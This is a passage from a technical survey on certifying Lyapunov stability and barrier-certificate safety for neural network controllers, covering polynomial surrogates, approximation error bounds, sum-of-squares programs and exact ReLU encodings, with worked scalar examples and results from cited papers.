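An early example is VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. It trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy and gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. For a cart that balances a pole, they first extracted a tree from a neural network. Both earned a perfect reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They then extracted a tree from an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a model-based controller. This tree had three nodes and a linear policy at each leaf, and an SOS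 program found a region of stability for it in 3.9 seconds. The region contains every state whose four coordinates are all within 0.03 of the target.

This result uses a degree-5 Taylor approximation of the dynamics. Bastani and colleagues define the region as the overlap between the region of attraction of one leaf's linear policy and the states where the tree uses that leaf. A trajectory can leave this overlap, as it can any checked region, so only a sublevel set inside it would be safe to claim.

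A proof about an extracted policy does not carry over to the original network, and a flaw may not either. In a simplified version of the video game Pong, Bastani and colleagues found a starting position from which their extracted tree lost the ball but the original network did not. The reverse happens in the scalar example. From x = 1.51, the cubic surrogate moves the state to about 1.497 and on toward the target, but the real policy moves it to 1.52 and then farther away. A valid certificate for the surrogate that included 1.51 would therefore be false for the network.

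More recent work also uses a polynomial as the deployed controller. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Controller Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Reinforcement Learning and PAC Approximation*, train a network by reinforcement learning, fit a polynomial controller to it with an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, and verify the polynomial. The probabilistic bound is acceptable here because the safety proof concerns the polynomial itself. In a fixed-policy search, the network remains the controller, so the same bound would leave some chance that the certificate is wrong.

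### Published uses for neural controllers

Most published work that replaces a neural controller with a polynomial looks for barrier certificates, which prove safety instead of stability. A barrier certificate is a function B that is nonnegative on the starting states, negative on the unsafe states, and increasing along trajectories wherever B = 0, so no trajectory from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. The last requirement, like the Lyapunov decrease condition, constrains a derivative along trajectories, in this case ∇B · F, so the same substitution works.

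*Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations* (Sha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) approximates the controller by a polynomial with a bounded error and uses the approximate system to generate candidate certificates. An SMT solver then identifies the real certificates among them. This approach also suits a Lyapunov search. If the final check uses the network itself, the polynomial only has to be accurate enough to produce a candidate V.

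*An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaces the trained network with a Bernstein polynomial plus a bounded error, then computes the largest set of starting states that the method can prove safe. If that set doesn't cover the required one, the method adjusts the barrier certificate and retrains the network. With a frozen network, a user would have to stop after the first pass and accept the set already proved safe. A successor, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), combines polynomial approximation with a neural barrier certificate verified using SOS. It also retrains the controller if verification fails. Both papers report results for systems with up to 12 state variables.

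Such sizes are possible when the polynomials have low degree. If the dynamics are cubic in the state and linear in the action, with a constant input matrix, and if the certificate is quadratic and the surrogate has degree 3 or less, the continuous-time condition has degree 4. With 12 variables, Q then has only 91 rows. Zeng, Yang and colleagues tested six nonlinear systems with up to seven state variables. They used quadratic surrogates for all six and quadratic certificates for five. But their networks had a single hidden layer of 16 units and had learned to imitate model predictive controllers. A larger network trained by reinforcement learning may be much harder to approximate with a quadratic.

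The barrier search also contains a product of unknowns, which makes it nonconvex. SOS programs usually express "increasing wherever B = 0" by requiring ∇B · F − λB to be positive for some polynomial λ, which must be found along with B. Zeng, Yang and colleagues give this problem to a specialized solver. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning*, instead train a candidate B first. With B fixed, only the multipliers are unknown, and the check consists of three convex feasibility problems. *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* does the same for systems that switch between several sets of equations. Similarly, a learner can supply a candidate V for a frozen policy, and SOS can then be used to check V and find the largest valid ρ.

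## Bounding the error of the polynomial replacement

A Lyapunov proof for the surrogate p also holds for the network π if the user can bound the approximation error e(x) = π(x) − p(x) throughout D and show that V decreases for every error within the bound. With a constant bound, one can usually prove only that the state gets close to the target. Proving convergence to the target requires a bound that shrinks to zero at the target.

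### Requiring decrease for every allowed error

Let W(x) be the set of errors that the bound allows at the state x. For dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + Bu, the robust decrease condition is

∇V(x) · (f(x) + B(p(x) + w)) < 0 for every x in D except the origin and every w in W(x).

In discrete time, the condition is V(f(x, p(x) + w)) < V(x) for the same x and w. The actual error e(x) is one of the allowed values of w, so V also decreases under the network, and the proof needs only the bound on e(x).

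A sum-of-squares program can handle w in two ways. The continuous-time condition is linear in w, so if each input's error lies between −ε and ε, the worst case is at a corner of this box. It is then enough to prove the condition at each corner, which means two polynomial conditions for one input (w = ε and w = −ε) and 2ᵐ for m inputs. Alternatively, w can be an extra variable, with a multiplier for an inequality such as ε² − w² ≥ 0. This makes the matrices larger. With six state variables and a half-degree of 4, one extra variable raises the number of rows from 210 to 330.

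### Uniform and proportional bounds

Suppose the scalar system ẋ = x + u has the surrogate p(x) = −2x and the Lyapunov candidate V = x²/2. The network applies u = −2x + e(x), where e(x) is the surrogate's error, so the closed loop is ẋ = −x + e(x) and V changes at the rate −x² + x·e(x).

Suppose first that the bound is uniform, |e(x)| ≤ ε. The rate is then at most −|x|(|x| − ε), which is negative only where |x| > ε. The state approaches the interval from −ε to ε and enters any slightly larger interval in finite time, but the proof doesn't show what happens between −ε and ε.

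The state may in fact never reach the target. Consider the two-unit ReLU network

π(x) = −2·max(0, x − ε/2) + 2·max(0, −x − ε/2),

which differs from −2x by at most ε and satisfies π(0) = 0. It applies no control within ε/2 of the target. There ẋ = x, so the state drifts away and settles at ε or −ε. The target is unstable, however small ε is.

If the bound is proportional, |e(x)| ≤ L|x|, the rate is at most −(1 − L)x². When L < 1, this is negative everywhere except at the target, which restores the full proof. The condition L < 1 cannot be relaxed, because the policy π(x) = −x has L = 1 and leaves the state where it is. The network with the dead zone has L = 2.

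SOS can use the proportional bound directly. With the multiplier 1/2 for the inequality L²x² − w² ≥ 0, the condition becomes

x² − xw − ½(L²x² − w²) = ½(x − w)² + ½(1 − L²)x²,

which is a sum of squares for every L up to 1 and proves strict decrease for every L below 1.

The same distinction holds with more state variables. Suppose that V decreases at a rate of at least c‖x‖² under the surrogate, and that the norm of ∇V(x) · B is at most g‖x‖. A uniform error bound ε then proves decrease where ‖x‖ > gε/c, while a proportional bound L‖x‖ proves it everywhere if L < c/g. In the uniform case, the state ends up in the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball of radius gε/c. This set can be much longer than the ball. For V = x₁² + 8x₂², it extends 2.8 times as far along the x₁ axis.

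### How a coarse bound can leave nothing

The saturated scalar loop from the previous section still lacks its last step. The surrogate there is p(x) = −1.67x + 0.29x³ on D = [−1.4, 1.4], and the surrogate loop moves x to 0.33x + 0.29x³. With V = x² and a uniform bound ε, V must decrease wherever 0.33|x| + 0.29|x|³ + ε < |x|. The true largest error is 0.12, but a rough method might only establish a larger bound:

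| Bound on the error | Distances from the target at which V must decrease |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.18 to 1.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.31 to 1.34 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 to 1.20 |
| 0.40 | none |

As the bound grows, the proved range shrinks from both ends, and above about 0.39 it disappears, although the network has not changed.

A bound proportional to |x| completes the proof. The error is 0.17x − 0.29x³ between −1 and 1, and it is at most 0.17|x| throughout D. With this bound, V = x² decreases at every nonzero state with |x| up to 1.31, and the uniform bound of 0.12 proves decrease on the rest of D. V is therefore a certificate for the network on all of D, which is most of the true region of attraction, (−1.5, 1.5).

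The same collapse occurred with the Van der Pol controller that Wang and colleagues analyzed. Their solver returned an empty set with an error bound of 0.27, but not with bounds of 0.163 and 0.102. In 500 simulated runs that started in states certified for this controller or a second one, this controller kept the system within its safe limits 95.6 percent of the time, so the empty set was not evidence against it. The proof also had to allow for an outside disturbance of up to 0.05, which left less room for approximation error. When they partitioned the region, they applied the largest error of any piece to all of it. Giving each piece its own bound would be less conservative.

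Their goal was only to stay in a safe set, so V did not have to decrease near the target. A Lyapunov proof requires that decrease, and no positive uniform bound on the polynomial's error is small enough to establish it arbitrarily close to the target.

### Polynomials and kinks

A high-degree polynomial can match a ReLU unit closely, but the error falls slowly as the degree rises. Sergei Bernstein proved in 1914 that the largest error of the best degree-n polynomial approximation to |x| on [−1, 1], multiplied by n, approaches a constant. Richard Varga and Amos Carpenter computed this constant in 1985 as about 0.2802, so the error is near 0.28/n for large n. Since max(0, x) = (x + |x|)/2, the best error for a ReLU unit on the same interval is half as large, about 0.14/n.

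The case n = 2 is easy to check by hand. The polynomial x² + 1/8 differs from |x| by 1/8 at −1, −1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1, with alternating signs, and no other quadratic has a smaller maximum error. For a ReLU unit this gives x/2 + x²/2 + 1/16, with a maximum error of 1/16.

Approximating a single unit to within 0.001 would take a polynomial of degree about 140. At degree 7, the error is still about 0.02, and the previous section's discrete-time example with six state variables already requires a matrix with 38,760 rows. The network then multiplies each unit's error by that unit's outgoing weight.

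Smooth activations are much easier to approximate. For tanh(z) on [−1, 1], the error of the best polynomial eventually shrinks by a factor of about 12 each time the degree rises by two. Large weights remove much of this advantage because they make the function bend more sharply. For tanh(10z) on the same interval, the factor is only about 1.4.

These figures describe uniform errors. If the kink is at the target, the error relative to |x| cannot be made small. Let q be any polynomial with q(0) = 0 and slope a at the origin. Just to the right of the target, max(0, x) has slope 1, so the relative error is close to |1 − a|. Just to the left, the slope is 0 and the relative error is close to |a|. These two numbers add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. The line x/2 already achieves 1/2, so a higher degree does not help. If q(0) ≠ 0, the relative error tends to infinity as x approaches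 0.

Kinks can easily arise at the target. A simple way to guarantee π(0) = 0 is to train a ReLU network without biases, but then all its hidden units switch at the target. For such a network, L is at least half of |π(v) + π(−v)| for every unit vector v, whatever the degree of the surrogate. This lower bound is zero for every v only if the network outputs opposite actions for opposite states.

Whether a relative error of this size prevents a proof depends on how much error the loop can tolerate. For ẋ = x + u, suppose the policy's slope is −1.2 on one side of the target and −5 on the other. The surrogate −3.1x then has L = 1.9. Its closed loop is ẋ = −2.1x, which tolerates any L below 2.1, so the proof succeeds.

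A single surrogate with the error bound |w| ≤ L|x| fails for the loop from the third section that sends a positive x to −2x and a negative x to −x/4. The policy's slopes there are −4 and −2.25. A bound wide enough to allow the slope −4 on the right also allows it on the left, and a policy with slope −4 on both sides doubles the state's distance from the target at every step. No V of any kind can then satisfy the robust condition, although the real loop is stable. Splitting the region at the kink avoids this, because each side then has its own surrogate and bound.

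### Ways to compute a bound

The most general method combines sampling with a Lipschitz constant. In *ReachNN*, Huang and colleagues divide the region into a grid with pⱼ cells along axis j and compare the network with its Bernstein polynomial at the center of each cell. If Δⱼ is the width of the region along axis j and L is now a Lipschitz constant of the network, the error everywhere is at most

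L·√((Δ₁/p₁)² + … + (Δₘ/pₘ)²) + the largest error at a center.

The square root is the length of a cell's diagonal. Any state is at most half a diagonal from the center of a cell, so the network and the polynomial can each change by at most L times that distance. A Bernstein polynomial has the same Lipschitz constant as the function it approximates. For a least-squares polynomial, the user would have to bound the slope separately.

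To make the first term at most δ, Huang and colleagues use pⱼ = LΔⱼ√m/δ cells along axis j, rounded up. The total number of samples therefore grows roughly like (LΔ√m/δ)ᵐ. With L = 10, Δ = 2 and δ = 0.01, this gives 8 million samples for two state variables, about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for four and about 10²² for six.

The estimate of the Lipschitz constant can also be far too large. A simple estimate multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, with an extra factor of 1/4 for each sigmoid layer. Three ReLU layers, each with a weight matrix of norm 5, give L = 125, even if the network is nearly flat in the region of interest. Huang and colleagues reduce the estimate by computing which inputs can reach each layer. In one example with two state variables, they set δ = 0.001 and obtained an error bound of 0.0009995. Nearly all of this bound came from the gaps between samples, and the whole analysis took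 3,184 seconds.

Bernstein polynomials also have an error bound that requires no sampling. If dⱼ is the degree in variable j and Δ the largest width, the error is at most (LΔ/2)·√(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ). This bound is pessimistic. For a single ReLU unit on [−1, 1], it guarantees an error of 0.01 only at degree 10,000, while the actual Bernstein error reaches 0.01 at a degree of about 1,600. The best polynomial approximation reaches it at degree 14.

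Treating each unit separately, as *POLAR* does, allows a sharper bound. Because a ReLU function is convex, its Bernstein polynomial never lies below it. Huang and colleagues prove that the gap is largest at the kink, where it equals the polynomial's value, so evaluating the polynomial there gives the exact maximum error. Lowering the polynomial by half that value halves the error but leaves the polynomial nonzero at the kink.

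For smooth activations, the Taylor remainder bounds the error of the degree-k Taylor polynomial by M·r^(k+1)/(k+1)! at distance r from its center, where M bounds the size of the derivative of order k + 1. For tanh around zero, the polynomial z − z³/3 has an error of at most 16r⁵/120, which is 0.004 at r = 0.5 but 4.3 at r = 2, although tanh never exceeds 1.

These remainders also accumulate from layer to layer. In *POLAR*'s comparison on a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the earlier tool Verisig 2.0 produced remainders of about 10¹⁵ for the network's outputs by the fourth control step. *POLAR* completed all 50 steps, partly because it carries each remainder through the linear layers as a symbol instead of enclosing it in a new box each time. But its remainder in one state variable after 50 steps still grew about 600-fold when the radius of the starting set rose from 0.05 to 0.4. A Lyapunov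 search needs a bound over all of D, which is usually much larger than these starting sets.

Partitioning D into boxes helps with all these methods. Halving a box's width reduces the error of a degree-k Taylor polynomial by a factor of about 2^(k+1) if the network is smooth on the box, but only by a factor of 2 if a kink crosses it. Halving every box along every axis multiplies the number of boxes by 2ᵐ, so it is better to split only the boxes with large errors.

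For ReLU networks, mixed-integer optimization can find the largest error exactly. It maximizes the difference between the network and the surrogate under the constraints that mixed-integer verifiers use, with one binary variable per unit. If the surrogate is affine on each box, the program is linear. A quadratic surrogate makes the objective quadratic and nonconvex, which commercial solvers such as Gurobi can also handle, though more slowly. The solver returns the state where the error is largest, which the user can add to the data for the next fit.

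The same kind of program can check a proportional bound, ‖e(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖, by maximizing ‖e(x)‖ − L‖x‖ over the region, where the norm is the largest absolute coordinate. If the maximum is zero, the bound holds throughout the region.

### Networks that imitate a stabilizing controller

In a closely related problem, an engineer starts with a simpler controller that is known to stabilize the system, often model predictive control (MPC), and trains a network to imitate it because the network runs faster. The known controller takes the place of the surrogate. It also supplies V, because the optimal cost that MPC computes is a Lyapunov function for its own closed loop. The engineer then only has to show that the network's imitation error is small enough.

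Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, answer it for linear systems with two tests. The first uses the largest error ē. Under MPC, V falls to at most γV(x) at each step, for some γ < 1. The error can raise the next value by at most κē, where κ combines the Lipschitz constant of V with the size of B, so under the network

V(next state) ≤ γV(x) + κē.

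For any ρ between γ and 1, the right-hand side is at most ρV(x) as long as V(x) is at least κē/(ρ − γ), so V keeps falling until the state enters a neighborhood of the target. This argument again uses the uniform bound.

The second test concerns the region around the target where the MPC policy is linear. If the closed-loop matrix Ā there satisfies ‖Āᵏ‖ ≤ Cλᵏ for some λ < 1, the state converges to the target when the Lipschitz constant of the error is below −λ·ln λ/(Cβ), where β accounts for the size of B. With λ = 0.9, C = 2 and β = 1, this limit is 0.047. The neighborhood from the first test must also fit inside the linear region.

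Fabiani and Goulart compute both error measures exactly with mixed-integer linear programs. The second program uses the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a piecewise affine function is its largest slope on any piece. They applied the tests to six systems of masses connected by springs, with four to eight state variables and networks of 41 to 73 neurons. All six networks passed the first test, most of them easily. Four passed the second. The other two had Lipschitz constants of 1.49 and 0.8, above their limits of 0.14 and 0.1, but still performed almost exactly like MPC in simulation. Some of the quantities used to compute the limits were numerical estimates, so even the successful tests are not complete proofs.

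Computing the largest error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes, depending more on the number of inputs than on the number of state variables. Adding a second input to the smallest system raised the time from 13 to 225 seconds.

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied the same tests to networks of many sizes that imitate MPC for a double integrator. An error below 0.1673 was enough for convergence to a neighborhood, and the larger networks achieved it. Convergence to the target required an error below 0.0010 and a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436. No network had an error that small, and the Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too large.

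One reason is that training on sampled actions makes the network's values accurate but not its slopes. An error that rises by 0.001 over a distance of 0.01 has a slope of 0.1, more than twice the limit. The Lipschitz test is also stricter than the proof requires, because a small ripple far from the target gives the error a large slope but hardly changes the ratio of |e(x)| to |x|. Finally, the test is easier to pass over a smaller region. Schwan and colleagues computed the constant over the whole region where the MPC policy is linear, while Fabiani and Goulart used only the small neighborhood that the state reaches.

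Schwan and colleagues then checked directly, without using an error bound, whether the MPC cost decreases under the network. This check succeeded for every architecture except those with a single hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, and they attribute these failures to chance in training. It even certified very small networks whose errors were too large for the neighborhood test.

The direct check succeeds more often because it accounts for the location and direction of each error. In the loop ẋ = −x + e(x), an error of −5x speeds up convergence but violates the limit L < 1. For the power converter that Schwan and colleagues studied, the direct check proved stability even though the network's action differed from MPC's by 0.24, almost a quarter of the full control range, at one state near the edge of the operating range. However, the check is a nonconvex mixed-integer quadratic program, which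 is generally harder to solve than the linear program for the largest error.

For a frozen network, this is a reason to find V with the surrogate but check it against the network itself.

### Finishing the proof near the target

When only a uniform bound is available, a separate local argument can complete the proof, as it does for verifiers that exclude a small ball around the target. Here the local argument must cover the neighborhood that the uniform bound guarantees the state will enter.

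In the saturated example, the uniform error bound of 0.12 guarantees that the state comes within about 0.18 of the target. The network is exactly linear between −1 and 1 and halves the state at each step there, so convergence to the target follows immediately. Any ReLU network without a kink at the target is affine in some region around it, and a quadratic from the linearized closed loop can prove local convergence there. The neighborhood guaranteed by the uniform bound must fit inside a sublevel set of that quadratic, and the sublevel set must lie within the affine region. Otherwise, the user needs a smaller error bound or a larger local region.

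For smooth networks, the surrogate can provide the local proof. Requiring p to match the network's value and gradient at the target is a linear constraint on the fit, and it keeps the error near the target below C‖x‖² for some C. On a ball of radius r, this gives a proportional bound with L = Cr. For ẋ = x + u with a surrogate loop ẋ = −x and C = 3, V decreases at every nonzero state within 1/3 of the target. Any uniform error bound below 1/3 then proves that V decreases at the remaining states.

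Schwan and colleagues instead replace the controller near the target. For the power converter, they designed an MPC policy that tolerates input errors of up to 0.1 and trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. The network's largest error was 0.073, so the state is guaranteed to reach a small set around the target. Under their theorem, the controller then switches to a linear policy inside that set, which brings the state to the target. The switch leaves the network's weights unchanged but alters the overall policy, so it is not an option if the owner must deploy the network exactly as it is.

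An owner who cannot add a switch may accept convergence to a neighborhood of the target. Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, give a condition for this in linear systems whose matrices can vary within known limits. The condition uses only the largest approximation error and guarantees that the state eventually enters a set around the target and stays there. A smaller set requires a more accurate network. When the network is frozen, the corresponding step is to make the polynomial surrogate more accurate. In the scalar loop ẋ = −x + e(x), reducing the error bound from 0.1 to 0.01 shrinks the final interval tenfold. For a single ReLU unit, that reduction takes about ten times the polynomial degree.

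## Describing the neural network exactly instead of approximating it

Approximating the network with a polynomial always leaves an error to bound. For a ReLU network, the proof can avoid this error because a few polynomial equations and inequalities describe each neuron exactly, but it needs at least one extra variable per neuron.

### From one neuron to the whole network

A ReLU neuron with input z outputs y = max(0, z). The equation y(y − z) = 0 allows only y = 0 and y = z, and the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z select the larger one. For example, when z = −2, the equation allows 0 and −2, and y ≥ 0 rules out −2.

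We describe a whole network by giving each neuron's output its own variable. The input z of a first-layer neuron is an affine function of the state, and the input of a later neuron is an affine function of the previous layer's variables. For a network with 500 neurons, we need 1,000 linear inequalities and 500 quadratic equations, plus one linear equation for each control action. Only the values that the network computes satisfy all of them.

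Mixed-integer verifiers also describe ReLU networks exactly, but they usually check a V they are given. The polynomial relations fit directly into a sum-of-squares (SOS) program, which can search for V and prove the Lyapunov conditions at the same time.

### Korda's semidefinite program

Korda sets up the search for discrete-time systems with polynomial dynamics f. Let y now stand for the list of all neuron outputs.

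1. Write the network's relations for the current state x, which tie together x, y and the action u.
2. Add the dynamics as the equation x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the next state.
3. Write the network's relations again for the next state, with new variables y⁺ and u⁺.
4. Choose a degree for the polynomial V(x, u, y) and leave its coefficients unknown.
5. Require V(x, u, y) ≥ 0 and V(x, u, y) − V(x⁺, u⁺, y⁺) ≥ ‖x‖² for all values that satisfy the relations.
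6. Turn both requirements into SOS conditions, with a multiplier for each inequality and each equation.

Because the policy is fixed, the only unknowns are the coefficients of V and of the multipliers. They appear linearly, so solving one semidefinite program gives all of them.

Step 5 does not require V to be zero at the target or positive elsewhere. Neither requirement is needed when the conditions hold for every state. Adding up the decreases along a trajectory gives ‖x₀‖² + ‖x₁‖² + … ≤ V(x₀), so the state must tend to zero. Subtracting V's value at the target then gives an ordinary Lyapunov function.

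### Certificates that depend on neuron outputs

When the policy is frozen, each neuron output is a fixed function of the state, so the user can include it among the functions φᵢ used to build V. A polynomial in the neuron outputs is a piecewise polynomial function of the state, with kinks where the neurons switch, so V can have kinks in the same places as the policy. This restores some of the freedom lost because a frozen policy cannot adapt to V.

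The loop from the third section that sends a positive x to −2x and a negative x to −x/4 has no polynomial Lyapunov function of x. Its policy has two neurons, with outputs p = max(0, x) and q = max(0, −x). The function

V = 9p² + 2q²

equals 9x² on the right and 2x² on the left. Starting from 1, the state goes to −2, 0.5, −1 and 0.25, while V falls from 9 to 8, 2.25, 2 and 0.56. If p⁺ is the first neuron's output at the next state, the network's relations imply

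V(x) − V(x⁺) − x² = (7/16)q² + 7(q/4 − p⁺)² + 28·p·p⁺.

The first two terms on the right are squares, and the last is nonnegative because p ≥ 0 and p⁺ ≥ 0. V is therefore a certificate for every starting state.

The last term comes from multiplying two of the inequalities. Korda's program multiplies each inequality by a sum of squares but not by another inequality. If all terms are at most quadratic, as in his experiments, this loop cannot be proved stable without a product of two inequalities, so the test misses a certificate that the family contains. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* includes products of inequalities, which make the program larger.

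### Size and running time

With the exact description, the size of the SOS matrix depends on the number of neurons, whereas with a surrogate it depends on the polynomial's degree and not on the network. For 10 state variables, 10 actions and 100 neurons, two copies of each make 240 variables. The largest matrix then has 241 rows if all terms are at most quadratic, but 29,161 if they are quartic, which is far too many for a standard solver.

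Korda measured these solver times on a MacBook Air, for a quadratic V and networks with one hidden layer:

| State variables | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59.04 s |
| 20 | 0.94 s | 10.95 s | 31.77 s | stopped |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.41 s | 59.42 s | stopped |
| 50 | 45.77 s | stopped | stopped | stopped |

In the cases marked "stopped", the modeling software took more than two hours just to build the problem for the solver. Korda expected custom code to reduce that time dramatically. The figures are more than four years old and describe an early implementation, not a current limit. Depth was not an obstacle, since a network with 30 layers of 20 neurons each (600 in total) took 16.2 seconds with 10 state variables.

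How Korda built his random test loops helps explain why the program certified every stable one, despite the undecidability result. He drew a random matrix A for the plant and scaled it so that each step shrinks the state even without control. He also scaled the network's random weights. He then applied a random change of coordinates, which hid the plant's contraction, so that the state could grow temporarily.

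A change of coordinates does not affect stability, so all these plants were stable without a controller. The network only had to avoid destabilizing them. The loops in the undecidability proof also need biases, which these networks lack. The experiments therefore show that the computation is feasible for hundreds of neurons, but not how often it succeeds when the policy has to stabilize an unstable system.

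### A false certificate in local analysis

Actuator limits often rule out global stability, so a user has to restrict the conditions to a region by adding the region's inequalities to the relations. The weakened requirements in step 5 are then no longer enough. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) demonstrates this with x⁺ = 2x on the region |x| ≤ 1/2. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and

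V(x) − V(2x) − x² = 3.8x² − 3x⁴,

which is nonnegative throughout the region. V passes both conditions, although the state doubles at every step.

V has a local maximum at the target, so it falls as the state moves away. As the state goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4, V drops from 3.18 to 3.14 to 2.95. The next state, 0.8, is outside the region. The global argument doesn't apply, because it assumes V keeps decreasing along the whole trajectory.

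A second computation detects the error by searching for the largest γ such that the sublevel set V ≤ γ lies inside the region. The user then checks that V at the target is below γ. In the example, no γ works because every nonempty sublevel set contains the points 2 and −2, where V is zero. When the check succeeds, trajectories cannot leave the sublevel set. The minimum of V on that set must then be at the target, because V would have to decrease further from a minimum anywhere else.

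Earlier local analyses avoided the problem by searching only among functions such as xᵀPx, which always have their minimum at the target. This restriction rules out functions that use the neuron outputs.

### Two better local searches

*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification* offers two ways to keep them. The first uses the ReLU neurons to add terms to xᵀPx that are zero at the target and never negative. If a neuron is off at the target, its output y is zero nearby and positive past the kink, so V may include any positive multiple of y. If the neuron is on at the target, V may include a positive multiple of y − z instead, where z is the neuron's input. With a neuron that computes max(0, x − 1), for example, V could be x² + 3·max(0, x − 1), which steepens beyond x = 1. Every candidate in this family has a strict minimum at the target, so a successful search proves local stability.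 The user still needs the second computation to find γ.

The second method treats the region as an unknown of the form σ(x) ≤ α, where σ is a sum of squares that is zero at the target, and requires the next state to stay inside the region. Any V that meets the requirements of step 5 on such a region is valid up to a constant, and the whole region lies in the region of attraction.

This problem contains products of unknowns, so the method alternates between two steps:

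1. Hold the shape σ fixed and find the largest α that works.
2. Hold the multipliers of the region's inequality fixed and find a new σ, with the condition that the new region contains the old one.

The search starts from a small ellipse given by the linearized closed loop, so the policy must have no kink at the target. The certified region never shrinks from one step to the next.

### Numerical examples and a real robot

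One of the two numerical examples is a mass on a spring with nonlinear damping and a limited actuator. The proof covers every starting state and uses a V of degree four in the two state variables. The example also shows that the method can handle implicit networks, in which neurons may depend on one another in a loop.

The other example is an unstable system with two state variables. Once the second variable reaches 2 in magnitude, no permitted action can bring it back below 2, so stability can only be proved locally. The policy is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons, trained on 62,500 samples from a model predictive controller. Two more neurons limit its output. After training, a small adjustment to the output layer made the target an equilibrium, so this policy, like that of Chen and colleagues, was not held strictly fixed.

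The alternating search ended after seven rounds, when the solver's numerical tolerance prevented further progress. The certified region is smaller than the set of states from which the original predictive controller can operate, but it includes some states outside that set.

*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, the October 2025 follow-up, repeats both examples and reports the same regions. Its main addition to the search is a larger family of candidates for V that all have their minimum at the target.

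In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to a real two-wheeled self-balancing robot, 14 centimeters tall. The robot has four state variables, and its motors can receive at most 2 volts, which rules out global stability. Its Raspberry Pi was too slow to run the predictive controller they wanted, so they trained a network to imitate it. They then held the network fixed, proved local stability and estimated the region of attraction.

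In experiments, the network balanced the robot and performed better than a linear quadratic regulator. The model assumes that the gears have no play, but the real gears have some. The proof therefore applies only to the model, and the evidence that the robot behaves similarly comes from the experiments.

### Tanh and softplus networks

No polynomial equation describes tanh or softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + eᶻ), so networks that use them have no exact description of this kind. One option is an enclosure, a set of inequalities that the activation satisfies but other functions satisfy too. For tanh, the inequalities y(z − y) ≥ 0 and −1 ≤ y ≤ 1 keep y between 0 and z and no larger than 1 in size. V must then decrease for every output that the inequalities allow. A proof of this holds for the real network, but it must also cover many other networks, so the search for one may fail even when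 the real loop is stable.

The other option is to use a different activation. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification* proposes a replacement for softplus that satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = c.

These are the ReLU relations with a positive constant c in place of zero, which smooths the kink. The function cz/√(1 + c²z²) replaces tanh, where c is here 1.171. A designer who trains a network with these functions can describe the network exactly.

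Replacing tanh in an already trained policy creates a different policy, and a certificate for one does not apply to the other. The replacement differs from tanh by at most about 0.044, but it is 17 percent steeper at zero, so even the linearized closed loop may change.

The same work suggests analyzing existing tanh networks by allowing a bounded difference δ between the two functions. As with a polynomial surrogate, this uniform bound is not enough to prove convergence to the target.

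### Quadratic constraints

Looser descriptions lead to much smaller problems. A sector constraint only requires a neuron's output to lie between two multiples of its input. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the usual sector is y(z − y) ≥ 0. At z = 1 the neuron's output is exactly 1, but the sector allows anything from 0 to 1.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* gives a complete test of this kind for linear plants. It looks for a positive definite matrix P and nonnegative numbers cᵢ, one per neuron, such that

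(x⁺)ᵀPx⁺ − ρ²xᵀPx + 2Σ cᵢyᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0

for all x and y, with a fixed ρ < 1. On the real network the sum is never negative, so V = xᵀPx shrinks by at least the factor ρ² at each step. For a fixed policy, this is a convex problem in P and the cᵢ.

With 10 state variables and 500 neurons, the test has 555 unknowns. In Korda's program with 10 actions, V alone has more than 135,000 coefficients. The smaller test is more restrictive, because V must be a quadratic function of the state and the proof must hold for every network whose neurons stay in the sector.

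For ReLU, the sector bound can be too loose to prove stability. The sector always allows y = 0, so the proof must cover the case in which every neuron is off. In an ordinary network without biases, the control action is then zero, and V must still decrease. The test can therefore never certify such a network for an unstable linear plant, even if the network stabilizes it.

The certified example in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* has an unstable plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, but its two neurons are leaky ReLUs, max(z, 0.5z). Their outputs lie between 0.5z and z, so the case with all neurons off cannot occur. Even then, the test's bound on the total discounted cost is 21 percent above the exact value.

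A local analysis can use tighter sectors. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) describes a method by Yin, Seiler and Arcak that first computes the range of each neuron's input over a chosen region. If a tanh neuron's input z stays between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0.76z and z. If the range is −3 to 3, the factor 0.76 drops to 0.33. Tight sectors therefore require a small region, which limits the region of attraction that the method can certify.

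Slope constraints relate two neurons at a time and rule out more behavior that the real network cannot produce, but their number grows quadratically with the number of neurons. A network of 25 neurons has 300 pairs, and one of 500 has 124,750.

### Between the two approaches

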